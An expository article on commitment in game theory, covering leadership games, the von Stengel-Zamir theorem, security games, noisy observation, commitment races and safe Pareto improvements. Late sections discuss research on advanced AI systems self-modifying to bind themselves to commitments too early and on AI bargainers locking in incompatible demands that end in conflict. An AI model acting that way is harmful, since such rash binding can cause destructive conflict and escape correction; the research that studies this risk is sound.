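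The inspector can break the tie by changing its commitment slightly, but this is not always possible. Suppose a guest commits to a day train or a night train by buying a ticket she cannot exchange. Her host then decides whether to fetch her from the station. He does not mind going by day but would rather not go at night.

| | Host fetches her | Host stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Day train | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
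| Night train | 4, −1 | 1, 0 |

The day train is better for the guest whatever the host does, so she will take it whether or not she is bound. The host is then indifferent between fetching her and staying at home. She gets 5 if he fetches her and 2 if he doesn't. She would like him to strictly prefer fetching her, but if she gives the night train any probability, he will strictly prefer to stay at home.

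### Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, settle the general case for two players with finitely many actions each, including games with ties. They had circulated the result in 2004. It concerns equilibria in which the follower would give a best reply to every commitment, including those the leader does not make, so the follower cannot influence the leader with a threat it would not want to carry out.

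The theorem has three parts:

- The leader's equilibrium payoffs in the leadership game form an interval from a lowest value L to a highest value H.
- H is at least as high as every Nash payoff and every correlated equilibrium payoff of the leader in the simultaneous game.
- L is at least as high as some Nash payoff of the leader in the simultaneous game.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the two recommendations are independent.

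To calculate H and L, write a(x, j) for the leader's expected payoff when it commits to x and the follower replies with action j. Let X(j) be the set of commitments to which j is a best reply. Then

H = max over j of the largest a(x, j) for x in X(j)

H is the most the leader can get if the follower breaks every tie in the leader's favour. It is 0 in matching pennies and −1/10 in the inspection game.

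The formula for L leaves out any reply, such as fetching the guest, that the leader cannot induce by slightly changing its commitment. If several replies are equally good for the follower against every commitment, the leader can count only on the one that is worst for the leader. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) explains that L is the payoff the leader can guarantee itself against a follower who maximises its own payoff.

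**The bound on H.** Suppose that in some correlated equilibrium the mediator recommends action j to the follower. Given this recommendation, the follower's probabilities for the leader's action form a mixed strategy xⱼ. The follower is willing to obey, so j is a best reply to xⱼ. The leader's correlated equilibrium payoff is the average of a(xⱼ, j) over the follower's possible recommendations, so a(xⱼ, j) is at least this average for some j. If the leader commits to that xⱼ and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its correlated equilibrium payoff.

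Conitzer gives another proof. Finding the leader's best correlated equilibrium is a maximisation problem, with one set of constraints to ensure that the leader obeys the mediator and another to ensure that the follower does. If we drop the leader's constraints, because a commitment now holds it to its part, the maximum becomes H. Removing constraints can't lower a maximum, so H is at least the leader's payoff in its best correlated equilibrium.

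**The shift.** Suppose the leader wants the follower to reply to x with j, but j is only tied for best. If some other commitment z makes j strictly better than every other reply, the leader can commit to

(1 − ε)x + εz

for a small ε. Against x, action j is at least as good for the follower as any other, and against z it is strictly better. Against the mixture it is therefore strictly better too, and the leader's payoff changes only by an amount proportional to ε. The leader can thus get as close as it likes to a(x, j), however the follower breaks ties. A similar argument covers replies that always give the follower the same payoff, and it follows that no equilibrium of the leadership game pays the leader less than L.

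**The bound on L.** For brevity, we assume that no two replies always give the follower the same payoff. If we delete from the simultaneous game every follower reply that the leader cannot induce by a shift, the remaining replies still include a best reply to every commitment. Any Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore also one of the original. In such an equilibrium, the leader plays some strategy x, and its payoff is an average over the replies that the follower uses. Each of these is a best reply to x that the leader can induce by a shift. By inducing the one that is best for itself, the leader gets at least the average, or as close to it as it likes.

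### What the comparison of sets leaves open

The theorem compares two sets of payoffs without pairing particular equilibria. In both the leadership game and the simultaneous game, the guest can get any amount from 2 to 5 in equilibrium, depending on how likely the host is to fetch her. The theorem holds because H is 5 and L is 2, but it doesn't rule out that she would have got 5 without committing and gets 2 after buying the ticket.

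The guarantee is stronger in games that are non-degenerate for the leader. L and H are then equal, so the leader has only one equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as every Nash payoff. A game is non-degenerate for the leader if none of the leader's strategies has more best replies than the number of actions it uses. The inspection game meets this condition, because inspecting with probability 1/10 uses two actions and has two best replies. The guest's game is degenerate, because taking the day train is a single action with two best replies.

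Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution produce a degenerate game with probability zero. Such games still arise in practice, because people are often truly indifferent about things that matter to others, as the host is about fetching the guest by day.

These results apply to two-player games in which the follower sees the commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

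### When the leader gains nothing

Commitment neither helps nor harms in matching pennies, but it helps a great deal in the inspection game. Hancart gives a condition that explains the difference. Let V(x) be the leader's payoff from committing to x when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the follower has finitely many actions and V is continuous at the leader's best commitment, then commitment has no value, because some Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game gives the leader the same payoff.

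In matching pennies, a leader who plays heads with probability p gets V(p) = −|2p − 1|, which rises continuously to 0 at p = 1/2 and then falls continuously. The inspector, who inspects with probability p, gets −10 + 4p when p is below 1/10 and −p otherwise. V therefore jumps from about −9.6 to −0.1 at p = 1/10, the inspector's best commitment.

The proof starts from a best commitment x\*, which gives the leader V\*. If V does not jump at x\*, every commitment close to x\* has a best reply that would give the leader V\* against x\*. A fixed-point theorem then yields a nearby commitment x̂ and a best reply ŷ of this kind to x̂, such that no nearby commitment does better than x̂ against ŷ. Since x\* is itself nearby and gets V\* against ŷ, x̂ gets at least V\*. It cannot get more, because V\* is the most any commitment can get. The leader's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so if no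 nearby strategy beats x̂ against ŷ, no strategy does. The pair (x̂, ŷ) is therefore a Nash equilibrium that gives the leader V\*.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the guest's game, V jumps from nearly 2 to 5 at the day train, yet the simultaneous game also has an equilibrium in which her payoff is 5.

"No value" here means no value compared with the leader's best Nash equilibrium. Suppose two firms each choose one of two technical standards and earn nothing unless their choices match. The leader earns 2 if both choose the first standard and 1 if both choose the second. Commitment cannot earn the leader more than 2, which it already gets in one equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Commitment may still be worth paying for, because unbound firms might settle on the second standard.

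*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* proves that, in a non-degenerate game, if a fixed action is an optimal commitment, then that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. The follower has only one best reply to the fixed action, and would still play it if the leader mixed in a small probability of another action. If that other action did better against the reply, the mixture would beat the fixed action, so the fixed action would not be optimal. Therefore, when the leader can improve on all its Nash payoffs by committing, its best commitment is always to randomize.

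The other result is that when both players use all their actions in a Nash equilibrium, the leader can strictly improve on it by committing, unless its equilibrium strategy also maximises its worst-case payoff. In the inspection game, the inspector's equilibrium payoff of −2 is an average of −0.1 when the follower complies and −9.6 when it cheats, with weights of 4/5 and 1/5. Commitment allows the inspector to pick the better of the two. In matching pennies, the leader gets 0 whichever side the follower plays, so being able to pick doesn't help it.

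Commitment also has no value in the games that the paper calls weakly unilaterally competitive, which include every zero-sum game. In these games, if one player changes its strategy and raises its own payoff, the other player's payoff falls or stays the same. If the change leaves its own payoff the same, the other player's payoff also stays the same.

### How large the gain can be

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) measure the benefit of commitment by dividing the leader's payoff with commitment by its payoff without. They calculate one ratio for committing to a fixed action and another for committing to a mixed strategy. In the game with Up and Down, these ratios are 2 and 2.5.

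In the worst case there is no upper limit, even with two actions each. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, proves this with the following game, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | ε, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1 − ε, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left and the leader gets ε. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 1 − ε. Commitment multiplies the leader's payoff by (1 − ε)/ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Letchford changes the leader's payoff for Down and Right to 2ε to show that the advantage of mixed over fixed commitments is also unlimited. The best fixed commitment then gives the leader only 2ε, but committing to play Up just under half the time still induces Right and gives the leader almost ½ + ε.

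These ratios depend on where we put the zero of the payoff scale. In the first game, adding 1 to each of the leader's payoffs doesn't change how anyone should play, but it brings the ratio below 2. The leader never gains more than 1 by committing. An unlimited ratio therefore shows that the payoff without commitment can be a tiny fraction of the payoff with it, but not that the gain from commitment can be unlimited.

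Letchford proves that the ratios are also unlimited in simple security games, where a defender guards one of two targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. In the only Nash equilibrium of one example, the defender guards each target half the time and gets less than 2ε. If it commits to guarding the first target slightly more than half the time, the attacker always attacks the second, and the defender gets nearly ¾. As in the inspection game, the defender gains because its opponent behaves differently.

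Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model since 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. Conitzer reports a result by Korzhyk and colleagues that every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy in security games where a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it. A defender unsure whether attackers have watched its patrols can therefore use the same schedule in either case.

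Because worst cases come from games built to be extreme, Letchford and colleagues also study the average gain in games with randomly drawn payoffs. We can work out how often commitment helps at all in the smallest games, with two actions per player and all eight payoffs drawn independently from the same uniform distribution.

- In half of these games, one of the follower's actions is better for it whatever the leader does, so commitment cannot change its reply.
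- In one eighth, the simultaneous game has two equilibria in fixed actions, and the leader cannot beat the better of them.
- In one eighth, the only equilibrium is random, as in the inspection game, and commitment is almost certain to help.
- In the remaining quarter, the leader has an action that is better whatever the follower does, but the follower's reply depends on the leader. Commitment helps in about 30% of these games.

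Overall, commitment beats the leader's best Nash payoff in about one game in five. But real conflicts are not random draws, and anyone considering a commitment probably already has some reason to think the opponent would respond to it.

The Traveler's Dilemma shows how much can be at stake in committing first, even in a game not designed to test commitment. Two travellers each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other. If the claims are equal, each gets that amount. Each traveller does best by claiming one dollar less than the other, down to the minimum of $2, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim $2.

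| Game | Simultaneous game | Best fixed commitment | Best random commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Inspection game | −2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Up and Down | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 97 | 98.3 |

A traveller who commits to claiming 100 gets 97, because the other traveller's best reply is to claim 99. She does better by committing to claim 100, 99 or 97 with probability one third each. The other traveller can then do no better than claim 99, and both expect about 98.3. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* notes that the leadership solution is much closer than the Nash equilibrium to what people do in experiments.

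### A solution concept of its own

Conitzer has the impression that most game theorists see leadership as a different game, to be solved by the usual methods, rather than as a different way of solving the original one. He agrees that this view is correct but argues that it hides too much when the leader can commit to mixed strategies. Even a leader with only two actions has infinitely many possible first moves in the new game, one for each probability of playing the first action, so nobody can write the game out in full.

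Searching the possible commitments of a leader with ten actions, in steps of one hundredth, would mean checking more than four trillion of them and would still give only an approximate answer. It is much faster to work with the original game and use the formula for H. For each of the follower's actions, we find the best commitment to which that action is a best reply, and then we choose the best of these commitments. Finding each one means solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. No polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

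Conitzer also argues that optimal commitment is as legitimate a generalisation of the accepted solution of zero-sum games as Nash equilibrium is. In those games, the strategies that maximise a player's worst-case payoff are both its Nash equilibrium strategies and its optimal commitments. The two can differ only when the players' interests are not completely opposed.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* observes that giving a leader more actions never lowers its commitment value, while giving a player more actions can lower its Nash payoff. In the traveller's dilemma, a traveller whose only possible claim is 100 gets 97, because the other traveller's best response is to claim 99. If she can make any claim, her Nash payoff falls to 2.

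Anyone who uses commitment as a solution concept has to say which player leads. In the game with Up and Down, the row player gets 2.5 by leading, and the column player gets 0.5. If the column player leads, it commits to Left and both get 1. Each player therefore prefers to lead, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one does.

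## When commitment hurts in games

The two-player theorem gives a leader some assurance that committing first is no worse than moving simultaneously. It assumes that the leader can commit to any mixed strategy and that there is only one follower, who sees the commitment exactly and is still free to respond. If any of these assumptions fails, the leader may do worse by committing.

### Several followers

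Von Stengel and Zamir give a three-player example in which one player faces a team of two. The following story produces their numbers. A smuggler hides his goods at harbour A or harbour B. Two customs officers, who cannot communicate, each go to one of the harbours, and a search takes both of them. Each officer gains whatever the smuggler loses. His payoffs are:

| | Both officers at A | Both officers at B | Officers split up |
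|---|---|---|---|
| Goods at A | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Goods at B | −1 | −4 | 0 |

If all three choose at the same time, the smuggler has three possible Nash payoffs, leaving aside equilibria that only swap the harbours:

- −1, if the goods are at A and both officers go to B. An officer who went to A alone would prevent the search and gain nothing.
- −4/5, if the goods are at A and each officer goes there with probability 1/5. Each officer then expects 4/5 at either harbour.
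- −5/4, if all three toss fair coins.

Suppose the smuggler commits to choosing the harbour by a fair coin, and the officers know this. They can both go to A, where they find the goods half the time, so he loses 4/2 + 1/2 = 5/2 on average. Neither officer would do better by going to B alone. Both officers going to A could not be an equilibrium in the simultaneous game, because a smuggler who expected it would hide the goods at B and lose only 1.

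No other commitment protects him better. If he uses A with probability p, the officers can gain 1 + 3p by meeting at A or 4 − 3p by meeting at B, and the larger of these gains is smallest, at 5/2, when p is one half. But the officers may also respond less effectively. If he commits to A and each of them goes there with probability 1/5, he again loses only 4/5. He can therefore still get any of his Nash payoffs when he commits, but he can also get worse ones, down to −5/2.

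The smuggler can't escape this bad reply by changing the commitment slightly, although a leader with a single follower often could. An officer who expects her colleague at A still strictly prefers to go there too after a small change in the smuggler's probabilities.

In the simultaneous game, the smuggler is protected because the officers cannot coordinate in secret. If both could see a coin flip hidden from him, they could use it to pick a harbour together, and he would lose 5/2 on average wherever he put the goods. Once he has committed, they no longer need to be unpredictable, so they can coordinate without the coin.

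### Imperfect observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether a leader still benefits from moving first if the follower might misread its move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
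| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the simultaneous game, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader commits to S, the follower replies with S, and the leader gets 5.

Suppose instead that the follower receives a signal, s or c, which is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen S, it will play S whatever the signal, because it will assume that a c is an error. The leader can then switch to C without changing the follower's reply, and get 6. So the leader doesn't play S for certain in any equilibrium. There is an equilibrium in which it plays C for certain, because a follower that is sure of C ignores its signal and plays C too. The argument works however small the error rate is, as long as it isn't zero.

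*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) explains that the noisy game has the same pure-strategy Nash equilibria as the simultaneous game whenever the follower has only one best reply to each move. Bagwell concluded that the slightest noise eliminates the first-mover advantage.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Let ε be the error rate, and suppose the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The probability that the leader plays S and the follower wrongly sees c is (1 − ε)ε. The probability that the leader plays C and the follower correctly sees c is ε(1 − ε), which is the same. After c, the leader is therefore equally likely to have played S or C, and since the follower gains 1 by matching the leader in either case, it is indifferent between the two. After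 s, the follower plays S.

For the leader to be willing to randomise, it must be indifferent too. This happens when the follower plays S after c with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

which is about 49% when ε is 1%. The leader then plays S 99% of the time and expects 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 4.99. As ε goes to zero, this equilibrium approaches the outcome with perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that it survives as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

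In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S 1% of the time and has an expected payoff of about 4.01. In all three equilibria, the leader gets at least 4, its payoff in the simultaneous game. In this game, noise can therefore remove the benefit of moving first, but it does not make moving first harmful in equilibrium.

A leader can still lose by binding itself to S if the follower expects C. The follower treats the s signal as an error and plays C, so the leader gets 3 when it could have had 4. The follower believes an s signal only if it already gave S a probability of at least ε. A leader whose commitments people may misread therefore needs some reputation for making them.

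Huck and Müller tested a similar game on economics students in Berlin. In each of three groups, 20 leaders played five rounds, never meeting the same follower twice. In the noisy versions, the leaders sealed their choices in envelopes, and numbered chips drawn from an urn determined whether the signal written on the outside was right. The number of leaders who chose S was:

| Error rate | First round | Fifth round |
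|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Noise discouraged leaders from committing at first, but more of them committed as they gained experience. Huck and Müller take this as evidence for van Damme and Hurkens. They attribute the lack of improvement in the group without noise to boredom. Followers could open the envelopes after each round, so they could learn that leaders usually chose S, and believing this makes an s signal persuasive. The results may not apply where people rarely find out afterwards whether a signal was right.

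Other work is less encouraging for the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, found that evolutionary and learning processes often lead to the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that when the leader must buy an input from a supplier who sets the price, even mixed equilibria do not come close to the outcome with perfect observation.

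*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the positive result to games with several players. For almost all payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise is closely approximated by an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise. This doesn't guarantee that the players will reach that outcome.

A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing that action has the same effect on equilibrium payoffs as making it unobservable. In Stackelberg's model, a follower that is sure its rival has committed to producing 6 won't pay to check, so the rival would rather produce a different quantity. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, because the follower then has a reason to check.

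In Bagwell's game, randomising can again restore the leader's payoff from commitment. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 90% of the time and the follower looks half the time, playing S whenever it doesn't look. The leader's expected payoff is 5, the same as with perfect observation.

### Limited commitments

A leader may be able to rule out some actions without being able to commit to a specific one. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier consider a leader that can restrict itself only to certain sets of actions. If these sets divide its possible actions into consecutive ranges, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs in the simultaneous game and under full commitment. If they don't, the leader may get less than its lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

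The leader may also be able to commit only some of its resources. In a General Lotto game, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, each with a known value. The player that sends more to a battlefield wins its value. Players can randomise, and they have to stay within their budgets only on average. If both players value the battlefields alike, a weaker player with a budget of X_B facing a stronger one with X_A expects to win

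φ · X_B/(2X_A)

in equilibrium, where φ is the total value of the battlefields.

Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020), in *When showing your hand pays off*, ask what happens if one player can first publicly commit forces to a single battlefield. The opponent then either matches those forces and wins the battlefield, or withdraws from it. Both players use their remaining forces on the other battlefields. Chandan and colleagues prove that the weaker player never gains from such a commitment, however valuable the battlefield is.

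We can prove this in a few lines from the equilibrium formula. Suppose the weaker player commits t to a battlefield worth v. The stronger player can always afford to match it. If it does, the weaker player expects

(φ − v) · (X_B − t)/(2(X_A − t))

The commitment leaves the weaker player worse off because the remaining battlefields are worth less than φ, and taking the same amount, t, from both budgets lowers the ratio of the smaller to the larger, or leaves it unchanged if t is zero. The stronger player might prefer to withdraw, but only if that left the weaker player with even less. For example, with budgets of 1 and 2 and a total value of 1, the weaker player expects 0.25 without a commitment. If it commits half its forces to a battlefield worth 0.5, its opponent matches them and it expects about 0.08.

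In a zero-sum game, a player cannot gain by giving up strategies if its opponent keeps all of its own. A proof is still needed here because, as Chandan and colleagues point out, the commitment also restricts the opponent. On the chosen battlefield, the opponent can only match or withdraw, so it can no longer randomise as it did before.

This restriction allows a stronger player to gain from commitment. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the player can do this by committing more than its opponent's whole budget to a sufficiently valuable battlefield, which forces the opponent to withdraw from it. Suppose the stronger player has 1.5, its opponent has 1, and the total value is again 1. Without a commitment, the stronger player expects to win 2/3. If it commits just over 1 to a battlefield worth v, it wins v for certain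 and expects about a quarter of the rest, so the commitment increases its expected winnings whenever v is above 5/9.

A weaker player may also gain from committing if the players value the battlefields differently. Suppose the weaker player values two battlefields at 0.9 and 0.1, its opponent values them at 0.1 and 0.9, and their budgets are 1 and 1.2. By the formulas in Paarporn and colleagues, the game without commitments has three equilibria, which give the weaker player about 0.925, 0.871 and 0.417. If the weaker player commits 0.35 to the battlefield it values more, the opponent prefers to save its forces for the other one. The weaker player then expects 0.927, slightly more than in the best of the three equilibria.

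The margin over the best equilibrium is tiny, and Paarporn and colleagues report that it is usually about 1% or less. The gain over the second-best equilibrium can be as much as 20% in the cases they plot. The commitment is useful mainly because the weaker player no longer has to worry about which equilibrium will occur. But that player has to judge its opponent correctly. If it commits 0.34 instead of 0.35, the opponent does better by matching, and the weaker player is left with about 0.04. Committing 0.5 would be safer and still yields 0.921.

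A third player can also affect whether commitment helps. Chandan and colleagues study two defenders who face a common adversary on separate fronts and do not cooperate. A defender can sometimes gain by announcing a commitment, even when weaker than the adversary, because the adversary then divides its forces differently between the fronts. Announcing only that it will use less than its full budget never helps the defender.

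### Rivals that can also commit

A commitment made to influence a rival is useless if the rival has already bound itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve:

| | Rival goes straight | Rival swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| Swerve | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If only one driver can commit, that driver commits to going straight, the other swerves, and the committed driver gets 3. If neither can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight with probability 1/11 and has an expected payoff of 20/11, or about 1.82.

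Suppose both can bind themselves, but neither can see at the time whether the other has already done so. Let r be the probability that the rival has. Then:

- binding yields 3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r
- staying free yields (1 − r) · 20/11

Binding is better only if r is below 13/123, or about 11%. At r = 5%, binding yields 2.35 and staying free yields 1.73. At r = 20%, binding yields only 0.40, while staying free yields 1.45.

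This calculation assumes that a bound driver always goes straight and cannot back out. A driver who is still free sees the other's commitment before having to choose, and then swerves. If neither has bound itself, they play the equilibrium worth 20/11, and neither gets another chance to commit. Changing what happens when both are initially free changes the threshold:

| If the agent stays free and the rival has not yet bound itself | Binding pays if r is below |
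|---|---|
| Both swerve | 9.1% |
| They play the mixed equilibrium | 10.6% |
| The rival binds itself next with probability ½; otherwise they play the mixed equilibrium | 17.3% |
| The rival is certain to bind itself next | 23.1% |

The last two rows show how a race to commit can begin. If a driver thinks its rival is likely to commit soon, waiting becomes less attractive, so the driver will accept a greater risk of a crash by committing now. The rival can reason the same way. Since r probably grows with time, each would rather commit early, when the other is less likely to have committed.

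Having the option to bind themselves may leave the drivers worse off. If each must decide whether to commit without seeing the other's decision, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 13/123. Each driver's expected payoff is then 200/123, or about 1.63, compared with 1.82 if commitment were impossible. The probability of a crash rises from 0.8% to 1.8%.

The sum also treats r as independent of the agent's decision. If the rival is an exact copy in the same situation, it will bind itself whenever the agent does. An EDT agent would then expect −10 from binding and would stay free. A CDT agent would still compare the two options using its initial value of r, because its decision does not cause the rival's.

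Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that consequentialists can end up racing to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He uses "consequentialist" for agents that don't care about historical facts, such as whether someone's malicious behaviour created the options they now face. In a game of Chicken, a consequentialist driver whose rival has bound itself to go straight will swerve, because swerving is better than crashing. A driver that would rather crash than reward a bully gives its rival less reason to bind itself, but may crash if the rival does so anyway.

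Kokotajlo is particularly worried about people building advanced AI systems and letting them modify themselves. Such systems might be able to bind themselves quickly, before they work out which commitments are wise. He called his claims strong but vaguely stated and weakly held, though in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

If agents can predict each other, the outcome of the race need not depend on who acts first. An agent that simulates its rival and finds that the rival will go straight has a reason to swerve, even before the rival acts. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, originally argued that an agent could avoid this influence by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that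 the proposed solution could keep a conflict from escalating into a disaster if the two agents' commitments overlap slightly. Refusing to look also has a drawback in Chicken, because two drivers who both commit to going straight before looking will crash.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a similar danger in bargaining between AI systems. Two systems are competing for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand and only then discover that their demands total 120%.

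To see when locking in would be tempting, suppose that free systems would split the resource equally, that a free system would concede 60% to a bound one, and that incompatible demands leave both with nothing. If r is again the probability that the other has already locked in its demand, then, in percentages of the resource:

- locking in yields 60(1 − r)
- staying free yields 50(1 − r) + 40r

Locking in is better if r is below 20%. If a conflict would also destroy something else worth as much to each system as the whole resource, the threshold falls to about 6.7%. The possible gain is only a tenth of the resource, so even a small chance of a destructive conflict makes the commitment a bad one.

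A seemingly safer policy is for each system to demand 60% but back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni explains that a system might still keep its unconditional demand, because a rival that can see it would back down has a reason to demand more. With the numbers above, a system that was sure to face such a rival would get 40% by backing down. It would get 60% by keeping its unconditional demand, but only if the rival saw that demand before locking in its own.

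## Commitments that make no player worse off

The case for committing in Chicken depended on what the drivers would do if neither committed. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, and game theorists have no agreed method for predicting which one the players would reach, or whether they would reach any. Without a way to predict the outcome of unbound play, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a commitment is no worse.

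In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) avoid the problem by comparing games without predicting how anyone will play them. A change to a game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves every player at least as well off as the original game would have, however that game would have turned out. To prove this, we need assumptions only about how the outcomes of the two games are related.

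### The Demand Game

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
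| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. That leaves the four results at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war in which each loses 3. In one equilibrium Aliceland gets the desert, in another Bobbesia does, and in a third each demands it with probability 1/4, which leads to war one time in sixteen.

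The countries' parliaments leave the choice to expert commissions. Each parliament doesn't know what its commission will decide, and by default tells it to do as well as it can for the country. But the parliaments can also give public instructions about which actions to consider and how to value the results, and make these binding, for example by tying the commissioners' pay to following them.

In the SPI, both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, and pay them as if rival demands still led to war:

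| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same problem as before. The countries do not, because two unarmed demands are really worth 1 to each of them.

The artificial penalty is essential. If the parliaments banned armies but paid the commissions according to the real results, each commission would always do better by demanding the desert than by refraining. Both would demand it, and each country would get 1. A country that would have won the desert and got 2 in the original game would be worse off.

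Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed regardless, Bobbesia could send an army and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that contracts or programs that refer to each other can sustain any SPI as a Nash equilibrium between the original players. The proof requires that each player's average payoff under the default be at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

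### Matching the results of two games

Write Γ for the original game and Π(Γ) for the result that the representatives would reach in it. The new game, Γˢ, gives each representative some of the original actions and possibly a new utility function. It is an SPI on Γ if

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i, with certainty

Here uᵢ is the player's own utility function, even if the representative has a different one. The SPI is strict if some player also has a positive probability of doing better.

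This is a form of statewise dominance. Each "state" is one complete account of how the representatives would play every game, and the new game must be at least as good in every state the assumptions allow. The players therefore don't need a prior over the states.

An outcome correspondence is a rule Φ that assigns to each result of one game a set of results of another. It represents what the players believe about how the two games are related. The statement Γ ~Φ Γ′ means that if the representatives would reach a given result in Γ, their result in Γ′ would be in the set Φ assigns to it. If Φ assigns the empty set to a result, the representatives would never reach that result in Γ. We can reverse a correspondence, and we can combine one from Γ to Γ′ with one from Γ′ to Γ″ to get one from Γ to Γ″.

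Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some correspondence holds between the two games that sends each result of Γ only to results of Γˢ that are at least as good for every player. If such a correspondence holds, Γˢ leaves no player worse off. For the converse, suppose Γˢ is an SPI on Γ, and let Φ send each result of Γ to all the results of Γˢ that are at least as good for every player. The result of Γˢ then always belongs to the set that Φ assigns to the result of Γ, so Φ is the required correspondence.

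To find correspondences, they make two assumptions about the representatives:

1. **Dominated actions.** Representatives never play a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing it from the game does not change how they play.
2. **Identical structure.** If two games have no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, the representatives play them in the same way. Games are isomorphic if we can match their actions one to one so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

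We can now derive the SPI in the Demand Game. By the first assumption, we can remove the two unarmed actions for both countries without changing the result. The four results that remain have the same structure as the commissions' new game, if we match each armed action with its unarmed version. By the second assumption, the commissions would therefore make matching choices. Chaining the two correspondences gives:

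| Original result | Payoffs | New result | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands, unarmed | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands, unarmed | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain, unarmed | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain 4 in the first. The SPI is strict if the original game had any chance of ending in war.

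Oesterheld and Conitzer's second assumption is only that some matching between two games holds, because a game can match itself in several ways. For example, we can relabel rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock without changing the structure of rock-paper-scissors. If every matching had to hold, a player who would choose rock would also have to choose paper. The weaker assumption is enough to prove an SPI, because they show that if one matching between two games makes no player worse off, the same is true of every other matching between them.

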